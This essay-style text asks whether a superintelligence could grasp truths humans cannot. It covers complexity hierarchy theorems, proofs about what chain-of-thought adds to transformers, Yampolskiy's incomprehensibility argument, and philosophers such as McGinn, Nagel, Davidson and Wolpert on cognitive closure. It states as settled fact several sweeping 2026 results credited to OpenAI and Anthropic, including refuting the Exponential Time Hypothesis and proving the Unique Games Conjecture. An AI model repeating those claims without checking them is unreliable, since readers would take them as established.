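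They are right about machines whose memory keeps growing, but brains and computers have a fixed size. Without external memory, a mouse, a professor and a data centre each have finitely many states, so all three are finite automata. The theorem doesn't put a boundary between any two of them. They differ instead in how large a case they can handle and how they organise their memory.

### The hierarchy theorems

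Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. According to the theorem, if the time limit grows sufficiently faster with the size of the problem, a machine can solve problems that none can solve within the smaller limit. For example, some problems of size n can be solved in about n³ steps but not in n². The space hierarchy theorem is the equivalent for memory.

The proof uses a problem constructed so that no fast program can solve it. Leaving out some technicalities, the input is the text of a program, of length n. The task is to run that program on its own text for up to n² steps and then give the opposite of its answer. A machine with n³ steps has time to do this. But no program that always finishes within n² steps can solve the problem, because given its own text, it would have to give the opposite of the answer it gives.

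These theorems rest on no unproved assumptions. They show that a machine can solve more problems when it is allowed more time or more memory. But the problems used in the proofs are artificial, and the theorems don't show whether any particular scientific problem needs the larger allowance. The theorems also require the larger allowance to grow faster with n than the smaller one. Making a machine a million times faster at every input size doesn't change the growth rate, so for these purposes the faster machine belongs to the same class.

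A slow machine can make up for its lack of speed by running longer, but a machine with too little memory needs more memory, no matter how long it runs. For example, a machine whose only memory is ten on-off switches can be in only 1,024 different states once it has finished reading its input. If it then runs for more than 1,024 steps, it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself forever.

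A brain has too many possible states to go through them all in a lifetime. Still, the difference between more time and more memory explains why someone multiplying two twenty-digit numbers needs a pencil and not just more time.

Some resources that look useful add nothing to what a machine can solve. For example, random choices don't let machines whose memory grows only as fast as log(n), where n is the length of the input, solve any problem that they couldn't solve without them. The proof is among the results that OpenAI released in October 2026, which Lance Fortnow listed in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026).

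### How little a faster machine gains on hard problems

How much a speed-up helps depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. If a method has to try all 2ⁿ combinations of n switches, each additional switch doubles the work. A machine that is a million times faster can handle only about 20 more switches in the same time, because doubling 20 times multiplies the work by about a million. If a different method takes n³ steps, the same speed-up multiplies the largest n it can handle by 100, since 100³ is a million.

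The following figures are for a machine that does a billion steps a second and runs for one day.

| Steps the method needs | Largest n in a day | Largest n at a million times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| n² | about 9.3 million | about 9.3 billion |
| n³ | about 44,000 | about 4.4 million |
| 2ⁿ | 46 | 66 |

Running at a million times human speed would not give Bostrom's brain copy a new kind of ability on a problem that it had to solve by trying every combination of switch settings. It could handle only about 20 more switches than a human could in the same time.

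A better method can do much more than this. The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers (matrices) takes about n³ steps. In October 2026 OpenAI released a method whose steps grow only as about n^2.25. For tables with a million rows, this cuts the work by a factor of about 30,000, ignoring fixed overheads. The saving grows with n, whereas a faster chip speeds up every size by the same factor.

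The following month, OpenAI proved that no method built from arithmetic operations can have an exponent below 2.25. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Bill Gasarch writes that it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove this. Even a superintelligence can't find a method of this type with a lower exponent, because none exists.

### Proved limits and assumed limits

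Until recently, many claims about hard problems rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n switches and a list of conditions. Each condition names a position for each of three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Solving the puzzle means deciding whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Under the hypothesis, every method for doing this takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed number c above zero.

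In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow accepted that computer scientists couldn't be completely confident in assumptions such as the Unique Games Conjecture and a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but thought they were unlikely to disprove them soon. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and therefore its stronger version. As Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the new method solves 3-SAT in a number of steps whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer show that those problems are hard.

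The refutation doesn't help anyone solve a real puzzle. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store such a puzzle. A result can therefore overturn what computer scientists believed about a whole class of problems without letting anyone solve a real case they couldn't solve before.

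P versus NP is still open, as Fortnow noted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026). If P equals NP, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, so a forecaster can't assume that 3-SAT will stay hard for a superintelligence.

In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of a strong limit that needs no such assumption. It concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers. To find the "permanent", one multiplies together the numbers in each possible choice of one number from every row and column, then adds up the products. The "determinant" is the same except that half of the products get a minus sign. A 20-by-20 table has more than two billion billion products, but the minus signs allow a shortcut that lets a computer find the determinant in a few thousand operations. The permanent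 has no comparable shortcut. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), any procedure that computes it for an n-by-n table using only additions and multiplications needs a number of operations that eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

Anyone who understands the definition of the determinant can understand the definition of the permanent, which is slightly simpler. The two differ enormously in how much work they take to compute. Theorems of this type therefore limit how fast any mind can get certain answers, but don't imply that the questions or the reasons behind them are hard to grasp.

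### A perfect learner with a short memory

Cantlon and Piantadosi's idealised rule learner is more relevant to the question of understanding, because it has to discover a rule instead of following one. It builds rules from a small set of operations, such as pairing two items, repeating, alternating and reversing. Given abbabbabb, it can pair b with b, put an a in front, and repeat the result three times. It can then continue the sequence indefinitely.

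Cantlon and Piantadosi considered a learner that prefers short rules, as a scientist prefers a theory shorter than a list of the data. They compared the length of every possible sequence, up to a limit, with the length of the shortest rule that would produce it. A sequence has a pattern to find only if the rule is shorter. Otherwise, even a perfect learner does best to memorise the sequence, which gives it nothing to apply to new cases. They found that a learner that can hold fewer than four or five items in memory would find hardly any patterns.

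For example, someone who can hold only the first two or three items of the sequence ABAB in memory has not seen the pair AB repeat. Two items are also too few to distinguish the rule "repeat AB" from the rule "some number of A's, then as many B's", because both produce AB. The rules differ at four items, where the first gives ABAB and the second gives AABB.

The threshold depends on the kit of operations and on how one measures the length of a rule. If the kit had a very short command for "do that twice", the learner would notice repetition sooner. But some threshold would remain with any kit, because the very shortest sequences are too short to have a shorter rule.

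This is the best example so far of more memory producing a difference in kind. Learners on either side of the threshold have the same operations and search for rules in the same way. They differ only in how many items they can hold in memory, but only those above the threshold can form rules. Cantlon and Piantadosi use the result to support their theory that humans differ from other primates mainly in capacity.

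The model gives less support for another such threshold above the human level. A learner with room for ten items can notice a repeating unit of five but will miss a unit of six. Each increase in memory lets the learner notice slightly longer patterns, and nothing in the model suggests a second sudden change. Still, Cantlon and Piantadosi think that some rules are too long or complex for people to comprehend.

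The model also leaves out chunking and writing things down, the two ways people get round a small memory. Someone who has learnt to treat abb as a single chunk can hold twelve letters in four places. Someone who has written the whole sequence down can find a repeating unit of six by comparing the first item with the seventh, then the second with the eighth, and so on, while holding no more than a couple of items in mind. This takes longer, and she has to think of trying it. A creature that had never noticed any repetition might not think of it, and then extra paper wouldn't help.

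### What written steps add to a language model

AI models can also work with or without notes, and computer scientists have proved what the notes add. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer processes text as a string of tokens (words or parts of words), which it passes through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens at once. A model with 100 layers therefore performs 100 consecutive stages of computation in a single pass, whether the question is ten words long or ten thousand.

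Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, compare a single pass with circuits that also have a fixed number of layers. The simplest of these circuits have only "and", "or" and "not" gates, and the languages they recognise form a class called AC⁰. Adding gates that detect whether more than half of their inputs are on expands the class to TC⁰. TC⁰ is larger than AC⁰ because AC⁰ circuits provably can't detect majorities in inputs of every length.

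If a transformer's numbers have a fixed number of digits, a single pass stays within AC⁰. If the number of digits grows in proportion to log(n) and the model can be wide enough, single passes cover all of the larger class TC⁰. Extra precision is a purely quantitative change, and here it provably brings new abilities. As with the log(log(n)) theorem, though, the precision has to keep growing with the input.

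TC⁰ is still a narrow class. An automaton with 120 states, one for each arrangement of five cups in a row, can keep track of the cups through any list of swaps. Computer scientists believe that a single pass of a transformer can't do this for lists of every length, because each swap acts on the result of the previous one and the number of layers is fixed. Yet a single pass can count all the symbols in a string at the same time, so it can recognise equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, which a machine with one stack can't do. A transformer's abilities therefore don't fit on the usual ladder of machines, much as Kelly thinks animals' abilities don't fit on a ladder of intelligence.

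A model can do more if it writes out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the text it reads on the next pass. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the model's power grows with the number of steps, and Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey adds some later results.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What the model can recognise | Has anyone proved a gain over a single pass? |
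|---|---|---|
| None | Only languages in TC⁰ | – |
| About log(n) | Still only languages in TC⁰ | No |
| About n | Every language that a finite automaton can recognise, and some others | Only on the assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n | Yes |
| Unlimited | Everything that a universal computer can recognise | Yes |

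The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The model writes a token for each step of the machine. To find the symbol on the current square, it adds up all past moves to get the machine's position. It then looks back to the last time the machine was at that position and reads what the machine wrote there. The written text serves as the tape, and the network stays the same.

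The gain from about n steps depends on the unproved assumption that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. NC¹ is a class of problems solvable by circuits whose number of layers can grow in proportion to log(n), and it includes the problem of the five cups. Nearly everyone expects the assumption to hold, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even TC⁰ and P might be the same. Merrill and Sabharwal rely on another unproved separation when they claim that log(n) steps aren't enough to tell whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links. Assumptions of this type deserve some caution after October 2026.

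The gain from longer chains can be proved without any such assumption. Merrill and Sabharwal show that, for an input of n tokens, a Turing machine can simulate a single pass in roughly n² steps, and that a transformer with n³ written steps can do anything a Turing machine can do in n³ steps. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in roughly n². A transformer of fixed size can therefore solve these problems with enough written steps, but not in a single pass. For a 1,000-token question, however, n³ steps means writing a billion tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that running a large model for that many steps is probably impractical.

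The theorems also assume a slight change to the standard transformer design and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. They prove that suitable settings of the network exist, but not that training would find them. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models gain from longer reasoning.

A transformer that repeats the same operation and records the results can therefore do things that it can't do in a single pass. But this record is external memory, which people have had since they learnt to write. With unlimited notes, a transformer can compute anything a universal computer can, and so can a person with unlimited paper. The theorems give no reason to expect that a superintelligence could compute anything beyond that.

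### Yampolskiy's argument from machines to minds

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks we can learn something about superintelligence from results about simpler and more powerful machines. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that people will be unable to understand some of an advanced AI's decisions, even if the AI explains them with complete accuracy.

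Yampolskiy starts from the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks four types of machine from least to most powerful: finite automata, machines with a stack, machines whose memory is limited by the length of the input, and Turing machines. Each type recognises some languages that the types below it can't. He then compares people, who can hold about seven items in short-term memory, with a machine that could hold a trillion. To a person, such a machine would seem to have infinite memory. He concludes that people will fail to comprehend some of its explanations, just as a finite automaton fails to recognise some languages.

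Yampolskiy limits this conclusion to what "unaugmented humans" can do "in practice", and he concedes that people and superintelligent machines belong to the same class "theoretically, given infinite time". So the hierarchy is only an analogy, and his argument depends on the huge gap in speed and memory.

External memory weakens the analogy further. A Turing machine is a finite automaton with an unlimited tape, and Alan Turing designed it as a model of a person calculating on paper. Someone who loses count of the a's in a long string can make a mark for each a and cross one off for each b. With paper, she moves from the bottom of the hierarchy to the top. A superintelligence could be above her in this sense only if it could compute things that no Turing machine can, which Yampolskiy doesn't claim.

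In a later paper, *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), Yampolskiy argues that people could not do some tasks even with simple calculators. To show this for a given task, he suggests estimating how fast an average person learns it and showing that 120 years would not be enough. This is a sensible test of what people can't do in practice. His examples include judging from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes, which AI systems could do by 2020.

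The AI researcher Yann LeCun gives another example. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. If a surgeon cut them and connected them to a device that shuffled their signals in a fixed random order, LeCun says, the brain would never learn to see as well as a normal brain does, even if the operation took place in infancy.

LeCun may well be right, but the example is about skill. The patient could understand exactly what the device does, and an engineer could build a second device to put the signals back in order. Likewise, a doctor who can't spot a smoker's retina might still understand why smoking changes it, if someone found the reason. People may still be able to understand the explanations for patterns that their brains are bad at learning.

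### Recognising and understanding

The theorems are about recognition, while Yampolskiy's conclusion is about understanding, and either can occur without the other. A machine with a stack can recognise equal numbers of a's and b's without the idea of a number. A person who follows the argument about the 100 states understands why every finite automaton must fail, including automata with far more states than her brain.

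The second case also counts against a claim that Yampolskiy quotes from his own earlier work. He wrote that a human mind has a finite number of states, so it can never fully understand a mind with many more. But the machine with the pile of plates has unlimited states, and a few sentences are enough to explain it. Yampolskiy is right if "fully understand" means keeping track of every state, but people rarely need to do that to understand something.

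Fortnow gives an example of verification without understanding in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). In 1985 his adviser, Michael Sipser, asked him to read a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad. After many hours, Fortnow felt that he had checked every step, but when Sipser asked him for the intuition behind the proof, he couldn't give any. He says he only really understood the result years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it. More speed would have let him check the original proof sooner, but it might not have given him the intuition.

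Yampolskiy sets a very high standard for understanding. He requires an explanation to be completely accurate and a person to understand it completely. He imagines an AI that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a mortgage. If the AI mentions only the two most important facts, its explanation is inaccurate, and if it lists all hundred with their weights, nobody learns much from the list. He compares explaining a decision to compressing a file without losing any information, and points out that some files can't be compressed this way.

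However, if a decision has no description shorter than the full calculation, it has no pattern for anyone to grasp. Yampolskiy accepts that another AI would face the same problem, and that a system may not understand its own decisions. This would limit explanation in general, so it doesn't show that a superintelligence would understand something people can't.

That would require an explanation much shorter than the data but still too big for a human mind. Yampolskiy mentions explanations too long for anyone to survey, and these could certainly exist. A person could check one of them line by line on paper, and might break it into chunks she could understand separately. If its main idea only made sense to a mind that held a thousand items together, she could finish checking it without understanding that idea, like Fortnow in 1985. Cantlon and Piantadosi's learner shows that the number of items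 a mind can hold makes this kind of difference at around four or five. No theorem shows that it does so again at a thousand, or that chunks and notes couldn't make up for the smaller capacity.

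## Philosophical arguments that some truths are closed to humans

Nothing in the theory of computation shows that there are explanations people could never understand. But some philosophers argue that some truths lie outside the human mind's reach because the mind, like any other product of biology, has a particular construction. Other philosophers call them the "new mysterians". McGinn, who has argued the case at greatest length, thinks people will never grasp how the brain produces consciousness.

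### McGinn's argument about consciousness

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, McGinn (1989) defined a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead to a grasp of that property. A monkey's mind, for example, is presumably closed to the property of being an electron. Electrons are still real, and McGinn thinks there may also be real properties that people can't conceive.

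He illustrates this with an imaginary mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived, as the philosopher David Hume thought human ideas were. Such a mind could notice that a gas in a sealed container presses harder on the walls as it gets hotter, and wonder why. It could never find out, because the explanation involves molecules, which it can't perceive and therefore can't think about. So a mind can recognise a problem without being able to form the ideas that would solve it.

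McGinn assumes that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains consciousness, since otherwise consciousness would be a miracle. People could look for P by examining their own experience or by studying the brain, but he argues that neither will work.

Someone can learn what a pain is like by paying attention to it, but no amount of attention will tell her how her neurons produce it. Analysing the concept of pain won't help either, just as thinking about the concept of life would not have revealed how life arises from matter.

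McGinn adds that people can form concepts only of the kinds of experience they have themselves. Someone born blind can't grasp what it is like to see red, and no human can grasp what a bat experiences when it navigates by echoes. A complete theory of consciousness would explain the bat's experience, and he thinks nobody could understand that part without grasping the experience itself. People might still be able to understand a theory of human consciousness, so he also has to rule out finding P, the brain property that explains consciousness, by studying the brain.

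The senses present things as having shapes, sizes and positions in space. A surgeon can see the colour and texture of a patient's brain but not the patient's experiences. McGinn challenges readers to imagine any perceptible feature of the brain that would make its link with consciousness understandable. He thinks they will fail, because consciousness doesn't seem to consist of smaller things arranged in space.

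Scientists often infer things that they can't perceive, so McGinn needs a further step. He proposes a principle of "homogeneity", that the concepts people introduce to explain their observations are of the same general kind as what they observed. People arrived at the concept of a molecule, for example, by thinking of ordinary objects on a much smaller scale. Observations of the brain are all physical, and physical causes are enough to explain them. Scientists who study the brain will therefore never need P to explain what they observe, so they will never arrive at it.

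If McGinn is right, extra speed and memory would not help. He says in a note that our descendants would still be stumped, however large their frontal lobes became, if they still formed their concepts through perception and introspection. He suspects that the missing theory is fairly simple, because consciousness appeared early in evolution. He writes that "it is not the size of the problem but its type" that defeats us. On his view, Bostrom's sped-up copy of a human brain would fail for the same reason as the original.

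McGinn allows that a very different mind might solve the mind-body problem. It would have to think about brains and consciousness the way people think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection. If no such mind is possible, even a superintelligence could not solve the problem.

This concession weakens his argument, because people already have mathematical concepts and use them to explain what they observe. Quantum mechanics usually describes a physical system with complex numbers, which involve the square root of minus one. The squares of their magnitudes give the probabilities of different results. Nobody could have reached this idea by imagining ordinary objects on a smaller scale. If physicists can use mathematics to form ideas so unlike what they perceive, they might be able to use it to understand P as well.

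McGinn also considers the two routes to P separately, but researchers can combine them by recording a person's brain activity and asking what she is experiencing. Consciousness is then part of what they are trying to explain, so the principle of homogeneity no longer rules out P. McGinn could reply that they will find only correlations and never see why these hold. He may be right, but this is a prediction about future research, and he hasn't derived it from how people form concepts.

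The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1998) described his position as close to McGinn's "but without his pessimism". He thinks people would need a way of viewing the brain in which they could see it as tasting chocolate. He admits this is inconceivable now, but doesn't conclude that it always will be.

### Having a theory and finding it intuitive

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses two senses of "understanding". People are *representationally* closed to something if they could never produce a true theory of it. They are *psychologically* closed to a theory if they could never grasp it intuitively, even with the theory in front of them. People could be closed in both ways, in either one alone, or in neither.

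| | People can grasp the theory they have | People can't grasp the theory |
|---|---|---|
| **People can produce the true theory** | Much of everyday science | Possibly quantum mechanics |
| **People can't produce the true theory** | They may be satisfied with a false one, as McGinn thinks many philosophers of mind are | Consciousness, according to McGinn |

In his 1993 book *Problems in Philosophy*, McGinn wrote that when he thinks about consciousness "the head spins in theoretical disarray". Vlerick and Boudry reply that this confusion is evidence only of psychological closure. Physicists find it bewildering that a particle can be in two places at once, yet their equations describe such particles accurately. A correct theory of consciousness could bewilder people just as much.

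This objection is stronger against the book than against the 1989 paper. The principle of homogeneity is about which concepts people can form, so if true, it would rule out the theory itself. But McGinn also challenges readers to imagine a feature of the brain that would remove the mystery. That challenge does depend on what readers find intuitively satisfying, so Vlerick and Boudry have a point there.

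Hall's example of four-dimensional objects also suggests that people can understand a theory they can't picture. A four-dimensional cube has 16 corners because each added dimension doubles the number. Sliding a line sideways turns its two ends into the four corners of a square, and sliding the square in a third direction gives the eight corners of a cube. Someone who follows this understands why the answer is 16 and can work out the number for five dimensions. Psychological closure therefore threatens understanding only when people can't follow the reasons either.

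Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science*, argue that people can also extend their intuition, especially through metaphor. Newton explained planetary orbits by imagining a cannonball fired horizontally from a very high mountain. Once people were used to the idea of planets circling the sun, Ernest Rutherford could use it to describe electrons circling an atom's nucleus. Physics students still learn this picture, then learn where it fails. A beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the calculations, while an expert can often tell roughly what the answer should be before doing them.

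People extend their minds in other ways too. Instruments turn X-rays into visible images, and computers run climate models that nobody could work through in their head. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson particle, but Boudry and colleagues hold that the scientific community does. They point out that people can combine these aids in endless ways and will invent new ones. To prove that a problem is closed, McGinn would have to show that no possible combination would bring people any closer to solving it.

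That is a fair demand of someone who says people will *never* solve a problem. But nobody has shown that the right combination exists, either. McGinn could also reply that a metaphor describes a new thing in terms of a familiar one, as his principle of homogeneity would lead him to expect. If an explanation makes sense only to someone who can consider all its parts together, it may not help that each member of a community understands one part.

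Boudry and colleagues think that if science does have a limit, reaching it will be like walking into a swamp, where each step takes more effort than the last, rather than hitting a wall. More speed and memory would help a lot if progress slowed in this way, but they would only bring people sooner to a limit like McGinn's, which no amount of effort can overcome.

### Chomsky's mysteries and Fodor's bounded minds

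Chomsky distinguishes "problems", which people can in principle solve, from "mysteries", which they can't. He thinks people have a "science-forming faculty", the mental abilities they use in scientific inquiry, and that anyone who accepts modern biology must accept that this faculty has limits. Boudry and colleagues report that he calls this a "truism". He suggests that the causes of human behavior may be one such mystery.

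Chomsky also suggests that the abilities that make people good at some kinds of thinking may make them bad at others. McGinn applies this to consciousness. He thinks people are good at understanding matter in motion because they tend to think of everything in terms of space, and that the same tendency may prevent them from understanding the mind. More speed would let people produce more theories of the kind they already favour, but it wouldn't correct such a bias.

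The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a more general claim in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He held that any finite mind has built-in structure that limits what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". He dismissed the idea of a mind without such limits as incoherent. His claim doesn't depend on evolution, so it would apply equally to a superintelligence.

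But a fixed structure doesn't always restrict a system very much. A universal computer has one and can still run any program. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, which can only ever do a few things, while people with their culture and tools are more like universal computers. This is close to Deutsch's view, although they offer it only as a possibility.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that even a universal computer cannot determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Fodor is therefore right that any mind that works like a computer has some limit. But this limit applies to every computer, whatever its speed and memory, so it gives a superintelligence no advantage over people. To show that a superintelligence could have thoughts that people can't, Fodor would need to identify a feature of the human mind's structure that rules out those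 thoughts and that another mind could lack.

Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, describes a milder limit. Human biology may prevent people from using some ways of representing the world but still let them represent every part of it. Alien scientists with very different minds might write theories that people couldn't understand, even though people could describe the same things in their own way. If human limits are of this type, a superintelligence might think in ways that no human could follow and still know only things that people could discover for themselves.

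### Understanding the question

McGinn observes that armadillos can't solve elementary arithmetic problems, and he sees no reason to think that people can solve every problem they meet. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to comparisons like this. A monkey can't understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers, so it isn't puzzled by them. But people understand the question of how the brain produces consciousness, at least well enough to argue about it. In a later book, quoted by Boudry and colleagues, Dennett added that anyone who frames a supposedly unanswerable question has begun "the very process that might well prove you wrong".

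Dennett's point weakens the comparison with animals, but being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee being able to understand the answer. McGinn's imaginary Humean mind can wonder about the gas, and young children often ask questions whose answers they can't yet follow. If Dennett is right that asking a question is the start of answering it, the rest is mostly work that more speed and memory would help people finish.

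There may also be questions that people can't ask. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, points out that a single-celled paramecium has no idea what a question is, yet questions and answers seem essential to people's understanding of the world. He asks whether there are other equally essential tools of thought that people can't imagine. Dennett's reply doesn't address this possibility, because people would not notice that they lacked such a tool.

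### Nagel's nine-year-olds and Davidson's doubts about translation

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel imagined people whose mental age stays at nine for life. They could talk and reason but never understand the general theory of relativity. If nobody else existed, the theory would still be true, although nobody could conceive of it. One of these people might suspect that there were truths none of them could ever grasp, and he would be right.

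Nagel then imagined beings as far above us as we are above the permanent nine-year-olds. They could correctly say that there are things humans can't conceive, and this would be true even if the beings had never existed. The argument shows that truths humans can't conceive are possible, which was all Nagel needed. It gives no reason to think that they are common, or that humans will ever encounter one.

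Nagel's conclusion also depends on who counts as "us", which, as the philosopher T. R. Edward points out, Nagel doesn't define. The essay *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* takes him to mean anyone whose mental capacities are not significantly above or below his own. On that reading, a person who had greatly enlarged her working memory might no longer be one of us. Deutsch would still count her as a person, so he could be right that people can understand everything even if Nagel is right that we can't.

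Nagel's argument doesn't depend on why the nine-year-olds can't understand relativity. If they can't hold enough in mind at once, a larger working memory might be all they need, and the higher beings might just be humans with more of it. If they can't form the necessary concepts however much they can hold in mind, a larger working memory wouldn't help.

Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, questioned whether it makes sense to suppose that other minds have concepts completely different from ours. According to Routledge's encyclopedia article *Conceptual schemes*, he treated a conceptual scheme as a set of languages that speakers can translate into one another, so two schemes would be different if nobody could translate between them. But people find out that a creature has a language by interpreting what it says, which means matching its sentences with its surroundings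 and with beliefs it could plausibly hold. If they couldn't translate any of its noises, they would have no good reason to think it was speaking.

Nagel regards Davidson's argument as a form of idealism because it makes what exists depend on what people can conceive. He imagines nine-year-olds who can't translate a lecture on relativity into their own language. If they followed Davidson's reasoning, they might wrongly conclude that the lecturer's symbols meant nothing.

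Davidson's argument is most convincing when translation fails completely. Forecasts about superintelligence usually involve a partial failure, in which people can discuss most things with the system but can't follow some of its theories. Davidson rejected partial failures too, arguing that when an interpreter meets a strange sentence, nothing forces her to decide whether the speaker has a different concept or just a different belief. But correct predictions would also be evidence that a theory means something, even if people couldn't translate it.

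If Davidson is right, no mind's concepts are wholly foreign to ours. People could always start from the parts of a superintelligence's language they could translate and try to learn the rest from there, and more time and memory would help them.

### Wolpert's argument from evolution

Wolpert, of the Santa Fe Institute, gives an evolutionary reason to expect that people lack some mental abilities. Gram for gram, brains use more energy than any other organ except the heart and the liver. Natural selection tends to remove features that use a lot of energy without helping an animal survive or reproduce, so he expects humans to have little more brainpower than our ancestors needed in the forests and savannas of Africa. If a complete science requires an ability that was neither useful to those ancestors nor a side effect of one that was, people probably don't have it.

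The argument doesn't show that any such ability exists. It also seems to rule out things humans do understand, such as quantum mechanics, which was no use on the savanna either. Wolpert is aware of this problem and suggests that people used tools and writing to extend their minds, then used their extended minds to invent better tools. But he doubts that this process has added any wholly new mental abilities. It may only have enlarged the ones people were born with.

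Boudry and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how easily we can go wrong when we infer what people can learn from what their brains evolved to do. Alien anthropologists study humans on Earth 40,000 years ago. Because human brains evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, the aliens conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time unless their biology changes. Human biology has changed little since then, yet physicists now understand curved space-time quite well.

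Some philosophers argue the opposite, that the world must be intelligible to us because our ancestors survived by understanding it. This argument isn't convincing either, because our ancestors needed to understand only a small part of the world, and rough rules were often good enough for that part.

Wolpert's point about the brain's energy use is mainly about quantity. If people can consider only a few things at once because brain tissue uses so much energy, a machine with a large power supply need not have the same limit, and extra memory might remove it for people too. But Wolpert also suspects that people lack whole kinds of ability. If he is right, enlarging the abilities they already have would not be enough.

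### What other species can tell us about our own limits

Wolpert also makes a statistical argument. Every other species we can judge fails to understand something in our science, and billions of species have lived on Earth. He applies Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates how likely something is to happen again if it has happened in all n cases so far. The rule assumes at first that every underlying frequency is equally likely, and gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). If the first ten balls drawn from an urn are red, the probability that the next is red is 11/12. If a billion species have all been unable to understand some part of reality, the probability that humans are an exception is about one in a billion.

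Wolpert calls the argument "admittedly crude". Its main problem is that the rule applies only if we know of nothing that sets the next case apart from the earlier ones. No other species can write, so the same calculation would give humans a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to write. Humans are clearly an exception there, and they may be one here too. Wolpert himself argues that humans are the only species to have developed advanced science.

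The result also depends heavily on which species are compared with humans. If only the seven other living species of great ape count, the rule gives humans a one-in-nine chance of being an exception. If only other species with advanced science count, there are none, so n is zero and the chance is one in two, which is the rule's starting figure before any evidence.

Another problem is that Wolpert counts a species as limited if it can't understand something in human science. Other species would fail this test whether or not humans have limits, so their failures provide very little evidence about human limits. They do show that the ability to do science is rare, but the first species to have a rare ability may have it only partly or in full.

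### Can symbols describe everything?

Wolpert's last main argument is about mathematics, which, like human language, always consists of finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if a tool that people developed for talking to one another could also describe all of reality. An ant that could describe the world only through scent trails might likewise believe that scent trails could describe everything. Wolpert suspects that mathematics seems to describe the world so well because people notice only the parts it can describe. He accepts that his own essay, being a string of symbols, could be incomplete for the same reason.

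If this is right, more speed and memory wouldn't help, because they would only let a mind handle longer strings of symbols. AI systems that run on ordinary computers would miss the same parts of reality as people, because these computers also work entirely with finite strings.

Wolpert nevertheless expects our successors, either genetically engineered organisms or AI systems, to be able to conceive of more than we can, and he thinks they will probably arrive within 50 to 100 years. He proposes that we then ask them whether there are things we can't conceive. If they said yes, we might have good reason to believe them and still have no idea what we were missing.

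## Comparisons between humans and other animals

Psychologists can study differences in understanding by comparing humans with other apes, although they can't yet ask a superintelligence what humans are unable to conceive. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor some six or seven million years ago. Since then, humans have developed quantum theory, which no other ape has shown any sign of understanding. This is the only known case of a lineage coming to understand so much that its close relatives don't.

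Charles Darwin held in 1871 that human and animal minds differ only in degree, and psychologists still disagree about whether he was right. If our ancestors gained human understanding just through more speed and memory, a difference in quantity has become a difference in quality at least once. If they needed a new type of mental machinery, that supports Vinge's guess that a dog's mind would be limited by its wiring even if it ran much faster.

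### New machinery or more capacity

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that only humans can reason about relations between relations. Many animals notice that two objects look alike, or that one member of their group outranks another. But even preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. Birds don't look like dogs, so a child who sees the similarity must be comparing the two relations. Penn and colleagues think people use the same ability to learn grammar, draw analogies, and explain events by invisible causes such as gravity.

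On their account, this requires a mind to separate a role from whoever fills it. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" involve the same people and the same relation, with the roles swapped. To understand both sentences, a mind has to link John to the role of lover in one and beloved in the other, without confusing him with either role. Holyoak helped build LISA, a computer model that makes these links by having the simulated neurons for a role and its filler fire in sync. Getting a neural network to do this proved hard, and Penn and colleagues infer that the ability probably didn't arise just from brains growing larger or processing more.

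Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that greater capacity was enough to set human intelligence apart from that of other animals. They define capacity as how much information a mind can store and pass per unit of time between its parts, such as memory, attention and learning. The biological reason they give for the increase is that the human brain produces neurons for its cortex, the outer layer, for longer before birth than other primates' brains do, so it ends up with more of them.

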